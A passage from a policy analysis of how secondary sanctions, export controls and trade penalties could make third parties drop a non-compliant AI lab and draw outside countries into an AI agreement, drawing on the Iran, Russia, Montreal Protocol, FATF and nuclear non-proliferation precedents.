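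Denying these inputs hurts both open and closed developers, since both need them to train their models. It also makes published weights less attractive over time, because a company that builds on K3 today will want a better model in a year or two. The danger from those weights may not fade at the same rate. Defenders can fix the software flaws that an old model knows how to exploit, but a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would remain just as useful for that. Even if Moonshot's next flagship model slips to mid-2027, everyone who has downloaded K3 can keep using it.

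## How do penalties on third parties work?

Lab A gets its chips and computing power through other companies, such as the firm that owns its data centre, the bank that handles its payments, and the dealer who finds replacement parts. Members can't order companies in non-member countries to stop dealing with the lab, but secondary sanctions can make it expensive for them to continue.

### The third party's choice

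A company that cares only about money should drop Lab A when the chance of a penalty times its cost exceeds what the company gains from Lab A.

The cloud firm that owns Lab A's data centre receives about $350m a year in rent from Lab A and keeps $50m of that after costs. It earns another $2bn a year in member countries, so it should evict Lab A if it sees more than a 2.5% chance ($50m divided by $2bn) of losing its business there. If it earned only $20m in member countries, it would have no financial reason to evict Lab A, because even the certain loss of that business would cost it less than losing Lab A.

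The same sum for a bank and a chip reseller, with equally invented figures, gives very different answers:

| Third party | Yearly gain from Lab A | Yearly earnings the members can take away | Stops when the chance of a penalty exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank with a large dollar business | $3m | $400m | 0.75% |
| Cloud firm with customers in member countries | $50m | $2bn | 2.5% |
| Chip reseller | $40m | $100m | 40% |
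| Cloud firm with few customers in member countries | $50m | $20m | never |

The bank is the first to drop Lab A, because one customer's payments are worth little to it. The reseller may keep selling to Lab A for a long time, since Lab A is one of its best customers.

It is easy to underestimate what a landlord gains by keeping Lab A. A data-centre operator that loses a major customer may still have to pay for reserved power, construction and interest, as Manoj Purush of the law firm Reed Smith pointed out, according to The Jakarta Post's *New US chip curbs prompt tighter bank scrutiny* (2026). A landlord with a waiting list would lose almost nothing by evicting Lab A, but one that couldn't find another tenant would save little more than the electricity, perhaps $20m a year. Eviction would then cost it about $330m, raising its threshold from 2.5% to about 16%.

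The loss may last longer than the gain. If Lab A's lease has one year left and the penalty would last five, the landlord is risking $10bn to earn $50m, and its threshold falls to 0.5%. The host government can counter this pressure by punishing companies that obey the members, as Beijing threatened to do over the Iranian oil refineries.

### What Washington can threaten

The United States has several tools for this, and they cut off different things.

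*Blocking* is the most severe penalty. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) freezes whatever a target owns within American jurisdiction and forbids Americans to deal with the target. OFAC can also impose a secondary sanction by blocking a foreign company that helps the target.

On 19 October 2026, the US government penalised an investor as well as the start-up it had backed over stolen AI secrets. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, had founded a Shanghai start-up called Zhisuan and claimed that it could copy Google's AI infrastructure. The State Department sanctioned Zhisuan along with MiraclePlus, an incubator that had given it seed money in return for a stake, and three entities linked to MiraclePlus, according to KSAT's *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022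 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) lists the sanctions on two of the incubator's funds. The sanctions block the funds' property and ban bank transfers and foreign-exchange dealings under American jurisdiction, American bank loans above $10m a year, and significant American investment. The only general exception is for importing goods.

The State Department didn't need a criminal conviction to impose the sanctions. A jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets, but a judge later dismissed the espionage charges and sentenced him to 12 months. According to Steptoe's *Sanctions Update* (2026), the law behind the sanctions had been used only once before, and never against a Chinese target.

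The Treasury can also threaten a foreign bank's correspondent accounts, which are the accounts at American banks that foreign banks usually use to make dollar payments. If the Treasury orders those accounts closed, the bank can barely serve customers who trade internationally. The payments also pass through New York, which brings the foreign bank within reach of American courts. The French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014 and agreed to pay almost $9bn for moving dollars on behalf of sanctioned Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients.

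The Commerce Department's *Entity List* restricts goods and technology rather than money. In March 2025, Commerce listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, saying it had developed large AI models for military purposes, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. A listing stops sales to a developer but not downloads of its models, as in Zhipu's case. A listing would be serious for Lab A's landlord, though, because the landlord needs American chips to stay in business.

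The last tool applies to Americans abroad. Since October 2022, US citizens and residents have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, wherever they work. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have barred US investors from backing Chinese developers of AI systems trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. These are in effect primary sanctions, since they bind only Americans, but they can cost foreign companies American engineers and investment.

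Government purchasing rules can force a similar choice on domestic companies. According to Steptoe, the October order that removed DeepSeek from federal civilian systems also covers tools built on DeepSeek's code, and it requires government vendors to keep both out of their own operations. A software company with federal contracts must choose between keeping them and using DeepSeek's cheap models.

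### Iran's oil

The best-documented secondary sanctions are those on Iran's oil. At the end of 2011, Congress threatened to cut off foreign banks' correspondent accounts if they handled oil payments to Iran's central bank. Banks were exempt if their country significantly reduced its purchases, so Japan, India, South Korea and others could keep buying smaller amounts. The European Union added its own embargo in July 2012 and barred its insurers from covering tankers carrying Iranian oil. The US Energy Information Administration estimates that Iran's oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to about 1.5 million in 2012, and they fell further in 2013.

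Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, and most of the sanctions ended in January 2016. Oil exports recovered to about 2.5 million barrels a day by early 2018. Trump then withdrew from the deal and restored the sanctions, this time against the wishes of European governments, which wanted their companies to stay in Iran.

Most large foreign companies left Iran under the threat of US penalties. The French oil company Total had spent less than €40m on an Iranian gas project. It said that American banks took part in more than 90% of its financing and that it had over $10bn invested in the United States. Almost any chance of a penalty was therefore reason enough to leave. By 2020 Iran was exporting under half a million barrels of oil a day, by most estimates.

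Exports were back to around 1.5 million barrels a day by 2024, and about nine-tenths went to China. Much of that oil went to small independent refineries that do little business in dollars or with Americans, so they resemble the cloud firm with only $20m at stake. The figures are uncertain because tankers carrying it turn off their tracking signals and transfer cargo at sea.

This record suggests that a coalition matters less to the initial economic damage than one might expect. The United States cut Iran's exports further acting alone in 2018 than it had with European help in 2012. But the 2012 campaign contributed to an agreement, whereas the 2018 campaign had produced no new one by 2024, and Iran had by then enriched uranium well beyond the old limits. That difference matters to a coalition that wants Lab A's host to join.

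Oil is also easier to hide than a data centre. A refinery can buy a cargo with false papers, while 20,000 chips stay in one building with one electricity bill. But Iran had to keep finding buyers for its oil, while Lab A needs only one landlord willing to risk the members' penalties.

### Banks that deal with Russia

On 22 December 2023, President Biden signed an order that let the Treasury block foreign banks, or cut off their correspondent accounts, for handling significant transactions involving Russia's military industry. A bank could be penalized even if it didn't know what the transaction was for. In June 2024 the Treasury widened the definition of that industry to cover practically everyone it had blocked under its main Russia sanctions, including large Russian banks.

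Banks in China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates began delaying and refusing Russian payments within weeks. China's exports to Russia in March 2024 were about 16% lower than a year earlier, after growing rapidly in 2023, and Turkey's fell by about a third in the first quarter. Chinese exports of the goods that Western governments consider most useful to Russia's arms makers fell from more than $600m in December 2023 to roughly $300m a month by spring. The timing suggests that the order reduced this trade, although Russian demand for Chinese cars and machinery may also have cooled after a very strong year.

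The threat had all these effects before the Treasury carried it out. The Treasury first sanctioned a foreign bank for this kind of evasion in January 2025, when it blocked Keremet Bank of Kyrgyzstan.

Russian importers then moved to small regional banks and paid middlemen to route the money, and China's exports to Russia for all of 2024 were about 4% higher than in 2023. A small bank near the Russian border with no American customers may have decided that it had nothing to lose. Lab A's bills would be much smaller than Russia's imports, so one such bank could probably handle them.

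### When companies go further than the law

Sanctions often also stop trade that they legally permit. American sanctions on Iran exempt food and medicine, but Human Rights Watch reported in 2019 that banks were refusing to process payments for medicine. They refused because a bank earns only a small fee on a shipment of medicine and might lose its dollar business if it makes a mistake about who owns the importer.

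Legal uncertainty has a similar effect. When the United States restricted Americans' work at Chinese chip factories in October 2022, the Dutch toolmaker ASML told its American staff to stop serving all customers in China while it worked out which factories the rule covered.

The US chip rule of November 2026 has produced the same caution among banks. The rule doesn't tell a bank in Singapore whom to lend to. But a data centre that can't get chips, or loses its main customer, can't repay its loan. Within two weeks lenders were delaying or reconsidering several deals, according to NDTV's *Billions In Data Centre Deals Grind To Halt After Chip Curbs* and The Jakarta Post:

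| Borrower | Loan | What lenders did |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge Data Centres (Malaysia; ByteDance is a client) | $6.6bn | some delayed while checking further |
| Zankore (Indonesia) | up to $3.1bn | stalled the sharing out of a signed loan, which remains undrawn |
| Aolani (Singapore; ByteDance is a client) | $480m | several reassessed |
| Digital Halo (Malaysia; Alibaba is a client) | $372m | one bank withdrew |
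| GMI Cloud (Thai site for Tencent) | $300m | at least one fund withdrew |

A bank that lent Digital Halo the full $372m at a margin of three percentage points would make about $11m a year. If Digital Halo failed and the bank recovered half its money, the bank would lose $186m. On those assumptions, a 6% yearly chance of failure would wipe out the bank's expected profit, even without any threat of penalties against it.

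The caution spread to countries where the rule is less strict. Lenders asked whether the American firm PaleBlueDot needs a licence for a South Korean site that would serve Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform. South Korea isn't one of the five countries where the rule requires a licence regardless of who the customers are. Analysts at the rating agency S&P wrote that operators and lenders would probably stay more careful even if Washington reversed the rule the next day.

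Lending has not collapsed, though. Borrowers in the Asia-Pacific region raised $36.9bn for data centres between January and 2 December 2026, 45% more than in 2025, and bankers still want projects with the right customers. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, expects new lending to favour data centres whose users are clearly not Chinese, according to The Business Times' *US chip restrictions could slow AI financing*. A coalition would want roughly this outcome, with lenders financing most data centres but not the one that houses Lab A.

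### The warning about Huawei's chips

In May 2025 the US Commerce Department published guidance that tried to discourage anyone in the world from using three of Huawei's Ascend chips, the 910B, 910C and 910D. The department reasoned that Huawei had probably made them in breach of US export rules, because advanced chip factories depend on American tools and software. Those rules forbid anyone to buy, sell, finance, service or use an item knowing that it involves a violation, and the guidance put every possible buyer on notice. The penalties it mentioned included fines, prison and the loss of export privileges.

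The department first said in its announcement that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. It soon replaced that sentence with a milder warning about the risks of using Chinese chips.

A week after the US guidance, a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 Ascend chips as part of a national AI project. Her office retracted the remarks within about a day, and the trade ministry said that the government had neither developed nor endorsed the project. The government didn't explain the retraction, but Malaysia's data-centre industry runs on Nvidia's chips, so going ahead would have put a multibillion-dollar business at risk for a small order.

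The warning seems to have had little effect in China, where Ascend chips are made, though it kept them out of a country that needs American technology. The research firm TrendForce expected Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80% of the Chinese market for AI servers in 2026, with foreign suppliers' share falling to 21% from 34% the year before, according to The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026). Many Chinese buyers can't get Nvidia's best chips anyway, and Beijing had told companies that helping to enforce the guidance could break Chinese law.

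The guidance is a useful model for a coalition if Lab A tries to replace its Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. Lab A's landlord would have to weigh Lab A's supply of chips against every other tenant's.

### The threat against Moonshot

The July 2026 threat against Moonshot targeted the developer itself. Singh reported in *Why Moonshot AI's launch has put Chinese startups in US crosshairs* that Kratsios accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable, building an internal system to hide large-scale distillation, obtaining servers with Nvidia's latest GB300 chips and using computing power in Thailand. Kratsios published no evidence that outsiders could check.

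Bessent told Fox Business on 21 July that if foreign models were stealing from American companies, "we have the ability to sanction them because of this theft", according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). He also raised the possibility of an Entity List entry, and BIS began investigating whether Chinese companies had obtained restricted chips.

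These threats would affect Moonshot very differently. A listing would restrict its supplies but leave its published weights available. Blocking would affect its finances. Moonshot was preparing to go public in Hong Kong within six months, after a final funding round at a reported valuation of about $50bn. Sanctions like those on MiraclePlus would bar Americans from buying significant amounts of the shares, and the international banks arranging the sale would have to consider the risk to their dollar accounts.

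According to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which relays New York Times reporting, senior US officials debated sanctions, a blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies' dealings with Chinese makers of open models. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta objected, partly because they feared that OpenAI and Anthropic would use the restrictions to secure their own position. The administration dropped the idea for the time being and turned to making American models more competitive.

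As of early December, the US government was not known to have blocked or listed Moonshot. The October sanctions concerned Google's secrets and a different company. DeepSeek isn't on the Entity List either, though an interagency committee approved adding it and more than 100 other firms in 2025. The government held off on listing them to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to AsiaOne's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*.

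The November rule did set Moonshot back, although it applies to the companies Moonshot rents from. The $150m Indonesian contract that Moonshot gave up required about half the money upfront, compared with the usual 15%, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). Moonshot would have had to pay about $75m for chips that might never get a licence. Such a rule can apparently make a customer withdraw before any supplier cuts it off.

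### How likely is a penalty?

Long delays in enforcement lead third parties to think they may get away with violations. American authorities had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and Nvidia partner, since 2024 over whether it diverted chips to China. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* reports that the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 23 November 2026, ten days after Bessent publicly complained that it hadn't. The additions made that day were the first since October 2025.

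Commerce also listed Apex, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore that had prepaid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2bn for computing power. Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling* reported that Commerce saw a "significant risk" that Apex was or would become involved in smuggling. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted any chips, and Megaspeed says it obeys US export controls.

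A cloud firm watching this for two years would have seen a very large prepayment and a slow, politically awkward investigation. If Lab A's landlord had put the yearly chance of a listing at 1%, that estimate would have been below its 2.5% threshold. Nobody can measure the chance that such firms actually had in mind. In the Russian case, by contrast, the Treasury threatened banks directly, and they reacted before it had penalised any of them.

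### What changes when a coalition imposes the penalties

A larger group can take away more business. Suppose that 60% of the landlord's $2bn comes from the United States. If the United States stayed out of the agreement, the other members could threaten only $800m, and the landlord's threshold would rise from 2.5% to just over 6%. The bank's threshold would rise more, because the other members couldn't close its dollar accounts. If its business in euros, yen and sterling were worth $60m, its threshold would go from 0.75% to 5%. A coalition without the United States could still deter a landlord whose supply chain depends on Dutch or Japanese equipment, but it would lose its leverage over most banks.

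A larger group also has to agree on whom to punish. In the United States, a committee of the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury departments adds entries to the Entity List by majority vote, but needs unanimity to remove or modify them (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024). The European Union needs unanimity among its 27 governments to impose any sanctions.

The voting rule can decide whether the landlord keeps Lab A. Suppose there are 20 members, each with a 90% chance of supporting a penalty, and a 20% chance that they gather enough evidence to hold a vote. If the vote must be unanimous, it passes only about 12% of the time, so the landlord faces a 2.4% chance of a penalty and Lab A is just barely worth keeping as a tenant. If a majority is enough, the vote almost always passes, so the chance of a penalty is about 20% and the landlord should evict Lab A at once. Real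 governments don't vote independently, and a single government with a firm objection would block every unanimous vote, which would make the unanimity rule an even weaker deterrent.

The EU nevertheless banned transactions with two small Chinese regional banks in July 2025, accusing them of helping Russia. Slovakia had held up the package containing the ban for weeks over a separate dispute about Russian gas. The choice of such small banks also suggests caution. A member with large exports to Lab A's host country might agree to punish a small landlord but not a national bank, even if the bank mattered more to the lab.

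How a company gets off the sanctions list deserves as much thought as how it gets on. If a landlord evicts Lab A but one coalition member can keep the landlord on the list, perhaps to help a competing cloud company, other landlords will have less reason to comply. OFAC's October sanctions came with a licence for winding down existing business, which gives partners time to leave. A coalition could go further and promise to lift a penalty automatically when inspectors confirm that the tenant has gone.

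Members would also have to decide how to treat companies owned by listed ones, because a listed company can trade through a subsidiary. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close that gap in September 2025 by extending Entity List restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed ones. About six weeks later, as part of a trade truce with China, it suspended the rule for a year from 10 November (BIS, 2025). Each member of a coalition would have its own trade disputes and could be tempted to offer a similar concession.

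Members would also bear unequal costs. Data centres account for 3% to 5% of loans at Singapore's three largest banks, compared with 1% to 2% at their global peers, according to The Business Times. Singapore would therefore lose more than most from a strict policy towards landlords. It might also resent the exemptions, since Nvidia's pause on sales to Southeast Asia appeared to spare American-owned operators, according to Investing News Network's *Nvidia Pauses Advanced Chip Orders in Southeast Asia* (2026).

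Even governments that want to cooperate have been poor at sharing evidence. Singapore said in November that it had received only "limited" help from the United States in its investigation of AI chip deals, despite repeated requests to the FBI and the Justice Department. A member asked to punish one of its own companies' best customers would want to see the proof first, and the member that had the proof might not want to reveal how it got it.

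## Did trade penalties bring outsiders into earlier agreements?

Penalties on Lab A and its landlord would restrain only one company. The agreement's members would gain more if Lab A's host country joined, because the rules would then cover every developer there. Governments have used trade penalties to bring outsiders into agreements on the ozone layer, money laundering and nuclear weapons, with very mixed results.

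### When does a country join?

A government that considers only its own interests joins when what it would lose by being shut out, plus the benefits reserved for members, exceeds what it would lose by complying. A country that is shut out loses sales and supplies, while one that complies has to pay for inspections and loses whatever it expected to gain from the AI it gives up.

The safety an agreement provides hardly affects whether outsiders join, because they are also safer if the members' limits make a disaster less likely. Each outsider therefore has a reason to free-ride, leaving others to accept the limits.

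The cost of being shut out grows as countries join, because each new member closes one more market. Suppose exclusion costs a country $1bn a year for every tenth of the world economy inside the agreement, and the benefits reserved for members are worth another $1bn. Seven countries are outside, each with a tenth of the world economy. Complying would cost the first $3.5bn, the second $4.5bn, and so on up to $9.5bn for the last. If the founders make up 30% of the world economy, joining is worth $4bn to the first country, more than the cost of complying, so it joins. The agreement then covers 40%, so the second joins too, and eventually all seven do. If a founder drops out, leaving 20%, joining is worth only $3bn to the first country, so it stays out, and so do the others.

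A treaty can guard against this by taking effect only once enough countries have ratified it, so that no country has to bear the burden of an agreement that too few others have joined.

The cost of complying with an AI agreement may also grow as countries join. If most of the world stops training advanced models, a country that continues has fewer competitors and could gain a larger military advantage. In the example, if being the only developer left were worth an extra $5bn a year to the seventh country, it would compare $10bn with $14.5bn and stay out. An agreement covering 90% of the world economy could still fail to attract the country whose membership matters most.

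### A club with tariffs

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) tested how well trade penalties could overcome free-riding on climate change. Members of his hypothetical club would all make polluters pay at least an agreed price for each tonne of carbon dioxide, through a tax or tradable permits, and would put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He simulated whether 15 countries and regions would join under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff, using 2011 data.

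In one example with a carbon price of $25, all the other rich countries have joined and the United States is deciding what to do. The table shows the yearly gain or loss for the United States.

| Tariff on non-members | US joins | US stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −$1.2bn | +$7.0bn | −$8.2bn |
| 4% | +$35.5bn | −$8.6bn | +$44.1bn |

Most of the change comes from the $36.7bn the United States could gain from tariffs on the remaining outsiders. If it stayed out, the other members' tariffs would cost it $15.6bn.

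In Nordhaus's simulations of a climate club, no country joined without a tariff on outsiders. When he started with the rich countries that had accepted limits under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and gave them no way to penalise outsiders, their coalition collapsed every time. At target carbon prices of $12.50 and $25, a tariff of 2% or more brought in every country. At $50, a 5% tariff achieved over 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff left some countries out, and at medium tariffs so few joined that the world's average carbon price was lower than with a $50 target.

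The club fails at a carbon price of $100 because the cost of complying rises steeply with the price, while the tariff's cost to an outsider stays the same. An AI agreement faces a similar limit. A mild penalty might be enough to get most countries to adopt O'Keefe's safety rules, which they could do cheaply, but it might achieve nothing for MIRI's much more expensive halt. Nordhaus also left out disasters that strike once emissions pass a threshold, which he expected to raise different design problems, and MIRI fears a disaster of roughly that kind.

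The tariff applies to all goods because a narrower one has little effect. Taxing imports by their carbon content, for example, would not affect American coal-fired power stations, since the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity. A ban on Lab A's services might likewise put little pressure on its host's government, because it would cost the lab only $620m a year at the rates assumed earlier. If the host sold members $50bn of other goods a year, a 5% tariff on them would come to $2.5bn, about four times as much, though buyers in member countries would pay part of it.

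In theory, small tariffs also benefit the country that charges them, because foreign sellers cut their prices to keep the market. By contrast, refusing to sell chips costs the seller money from the first day, and a ban on foreign AI services raises no revenue. Members of an AI agreement would therefore have less reason to keep up their penalties than members of Nordhaus's club.

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate. He proposed amending international trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation, which would require outsiders to agree to rules that penalise them. He presented the club as an idealised example and warned that it could endanger the open trading system.

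### When outsiders can answer with tariffs

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, dropped that assumption and let non-members respond with the tariffs that benefit them most. In their model, a few founders set up the club, and the other countries then decide in successive rounds whether to join. For each group of founders, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest carbon price at which every country would still join.

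| Founders | Highest carbon price | Cut in global emissions |
|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% |
| EU and US | $53 | 18.6% |
| EU, US and China | $89 | 28.0% |

The best possible worldwide policy would cut emissions by 41%. If governments added carbon taxes at their borders but didn't use them to penalize countries for staying out, they would achieve only 3.4% of what full cooperation could add.

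With the EU and the United States as founders, Canada, Turkey, Brazil and South Korea are among the first to join. China joins only in the fifth round, when many more countries penalize those that stay out, and India and Australia join in the sixth. The process is the same as in the seven-country example, but with real trade figures.

Every country joins in the model partly because Farrokhi and Lashkaripour searched for a carbon price that everyone would accept. The model's governments also consider only economic gains and climate damage, and don't mind giving in to foreign pressure. The more useful finding is that the founders determine how much a club can demand. The MIRI draft starts with the United States and China, which would make it a strong club. Without either of them, an agreement could probably demand only modest limits, because it would have a much smaller market and much less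 control over chip supplies.

### Would members carry out the threat?

A penalty deters outsiders only if they believe that members will impose it. Barrett argued in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that environmental treaties often lack believable penalties because punishing an outsider also hurts the countries that punish it. Deterring a country that gains more by free-riding takes a harsher penalty, which is less believable, so cooperation can be hardest to achieve when it would do the most good.

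Trade can also make a threat more believable. If members limit an industry at home, factories may move to non-members and export from there, which Barrett calls trade leakage. Leakage undermines the treaty, but it also gives members' companies a reason to demand a ban on those exports. An AI agreement would have the same problem if developers left for non-member countries. Companies in member countries that pay for compliance would lobby against letting Lab A undercut them, so the threat to close the market is fairly believable, although chip makers would lobby against closing it.

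Eichner and Pethig (2015) simulated climate agreements whose members threaten to stop trading with free riders. Depending on the countries involved, the embargo could be unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive. In some cases it would have held the agreement together, but the threat was credible only if some members paid others enough to make it worth carrying out. Members of an AI agreement could similarly compensate the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea for lost sales of chips and chipmaking machines.

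Barrett also thought sanctions were acceptable only against free riders, not against countries with no interest in solving the problem. Payments to poorer countries can make a threat of sanctions fairer by covering the cost of complying. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes a version of this, with funds that only members can use and lower tariffs on poorer non-members with low emissions. The largest emitters would get no concessions.

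### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs and halons, which damage the ozone layer that protects the earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs were then common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams, and halons were used to put out fires. From 1990 members had to stop importing these substances from non-members, and from 1993 they had to stop exporting them to non-members. They also agreed to bar non-members' products that contained the substances, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. A non-member that could show it met the limits was exempt.

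By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined the Montreal Protocol. Barrett credits the threat of trade sanctions with deterring countries from staying out. He also says that when Russia threatened not to comply in the 1990s, other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and that the hint worked. But donor governments also paid to close Russian factories, so the hint may not be the only reason Russia complied.

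The same difficulty affects the whole treaty. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them, and it expected to sell the replacements. In 1990 members set up a fund to pay for poorer countries' compliance, worth $160m over three years, with another $80m if China and India joined. China joined in 1991. India joined in 1992, as did South Korea, a major exporter of cars and refrigerators. These countries faced a closing market, cheaper substitutes and, for the poorer ones, an offer of money at about the same time. Every country eventually joined, so no outsiders remain to show what would have happened without the trade ban.

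Refrigerators cool just as well without CFCs, so complying cost countries little once substitutes were available. Whether advanced AI has a substitute depends on the agreement's terms. If members may keep developing models under safety rules, a country that joins gives up only untested models. If members must stop development altogether, a government that wanted to lead the field would find its older models a poor substitute.

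The ban was also easy to apply to refrigerators, because inspectors can test the coolant. The treaty also provided for a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with CFC solvents. In 1993 members decided this wasn't feasible. Trager's proposed ban on goods whose supply chains include AI would have the same problem on a much larger scale.

### The money-laundering lists

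The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the anti-money-laundering body that Ho and colleagues held up as a model, has about 40 members but judges the laws of some 200 countries and territories. It keeps two public lists, according to the Maltese news site BusinessNow.mt. The grey list names countries that have weak rules and are working with the FATF to fix them. The black list names high-risk countries that aren't cooperating.

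Grey-listing is formally only a warning, but banks and investors react to it. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), a study for the International Monetary Fund, used machine learning to separate its effect from other influences. It found a statistically significant fall in money coming into listed countries, averaging 7.6% of GDP. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study for the Inter-American Development Bank, found a much smaller fall in banking and capital inflows, of 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. A second method, comparing flows just before and after a listing, gave 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. These estimates may be too low, since firms can see a listing coming and pull out early.

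The loss seems to be enough to make countries change their laws. Malta, which the FATF grey-listed in June 2021, tightened its enforcement and got off the list a year later. The FATF's first blacklist, which began in 2000, named 23 countries and territories in total and was empty by 2006. A government can satisfy the FATF without joining it, so this is a precedent for getting outsiders to follow rules rather than for enlarging a treaty. Countries can also pass laws that are less effective than they look, and nobody knows how much the lists have reduced money laundering.

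An AI agreement could publish a similar list of countries that don't inspect their data centres. Lenders are already wary of projects with Chinese tenants, so they would probably pay attention to it. The threat would be strongest for a country that depends on foreign capital, such as the Gulf state. The small island has an economy of perhaps $2bn, so losing foreign money worth 2% of that would mean $40m less a year. Lab A's landlord receives $350m in rent, although most of that would go abroad to pay for chips.

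A country that serves as a haven for dirty money earns some banking fees, which it can often replace with other income. North Korea and Iran have much stronger reasons to defy the FATF, and they have been on its black list for more than a decade. A government that saw advanced AI as vital to its security would probably behave more like North Korea and Iran than like Malta.

### Countries that wanted nuclear weapons

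Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get help with civilian nuclear technology. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, recommend that AI agreements offer benefits in the same way.

India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 1974 it tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters of nuclear technology responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their export controls, and from 1992 they refused to supply reactors or fuel to countries without full inspections. India tested again in 1998. In 2008 the United States persuaded the suppliers to exempt India from the rule, which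 gave it access to much of the trade reserved for treaty members, though it kept its weapons and stayed outside the treaty. India's growing market and its value as a counterweight to China had made the suppliers unwilling to keep excluding it. A large country that stayed out of an AI agreement could hope for a similar exemption.

Pakistan also stayed out. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who had worked for a Dutch firm in the 1970s, took home designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. The United States cut off aid in 1979 over Pakistan's nuclear programme, but resumed it when the Soviet invasion of neighbouring Afghanistan made Pakistan a necessary ally. Pakistan tested its own bombs in 1998. The suppliers could slow its purchases of parts, but they could not take back the designs, just as members of an AI agreement could not take back stolen model weights.

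North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. UN sanctions have since banned most of its exports, but it has not given up its weapons. China, which accounts for most of North Korea's trade, has not wanted the sanctions to bring down the government there.

Iran stayed in the treaty but hid part of its nuclear programme, which an exiled opposition group exposed in 2002. After the IAEA found violations, the UN Security Council imposed sanctions, most of which ended under the 2015 nuclear deal. Wasil and colleagues point out that Iran kept to the deal at first after the United States withdrew, then reduced its compliance as American sanctions tightened. A host country considering an AI agreement could reasonably ask whether members would keep their commitments after an election.

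These four countries are the treaty's worst failures, so they give a misleading picture of how penalties work. South Korea, for example, dropped a plan to buy a French plutonium-extraction plant in 1976 after the United States threatened to reconsider its support. The political scientist Nicholas Miller found that the countries that started weapons programmes after American law began to threaten cut-offs in the late 1970s had little American trade or aid to lose. The threat of penalties apparently deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting programmes.

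Few companies can make advanced AI chips, and the same is true of enrichment equipment. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes using this concentration to set up a worldwide register of chips, with records of each change of owner, identity checks on buyers and checks on where chips are after a sale. But millions of firms use AI chips indirectly every day, whereas almost nobody needs a centrifuge cascade for ordinary business. Finding 20,000 AI chips would therefore be weaker evidence of a violation than finding an undeclared centrifuge plant, because an inspector would still have to find out what the chips were being used for.

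### How often do sanctions succeed?

The best-known count of successful sanctions comes from the economists Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott. In their 1990 edition they judged 40 of 115 cases successful, or about a third. They scored each case from 1 to 4 on how far the target met the demand, and again on how much the sanctions contributed, and counted it as a success if the product of the two scores was 9 or more. A later edition with more cases again found a success rate of about a third, rising to about half when the demand was modest.

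In 1997 the political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes and accepted only five. He argued that force had settled the matter in 18 cases and that the target had never conceded in eight. He classed six as ordinary trade disputes and found three impossible to judge. By his count, sanctions worked less than 5% of the time. Elliott replied that sanctions can help without achieving everything alone. Much of the disagreement is about what should count as success. If a coalition was prepared to bomb Lab A's data centre, as the MIRI draft allows, its sanctions could succeed by Elliott's standard and fail by Pape's.

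Newer databases are much larger. The Global Sanctions Data Base, first published in 2020, covered 729 cases from 1950 to 2016 and found that the success rate of sanctions rose until 1995 and then fell. It mostly records whether the target met the stated goal, which doesn't show that the sanctions were the reason. Another database, TIES, covers about 1,400 cases from 1945 to 2005, including threats that governments never carried out.

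Threats matter because, as Barrett pointed out, a sanction that works well never has to be imposed. Suppose governments make 100 demands backed by threats of sanctions. Forty targets give in at once. The governments impose sanctions on the other 60, and 20 of those eventually give in. A database of imposed sanctions would show a success rate of a third, although 60 of the 100 demands succeeded. Daniel Drezner, who studied American pressure over trade, labour and environmental policy, found that many targets gave in when threatened and conceded more than those that waited for sanctions.

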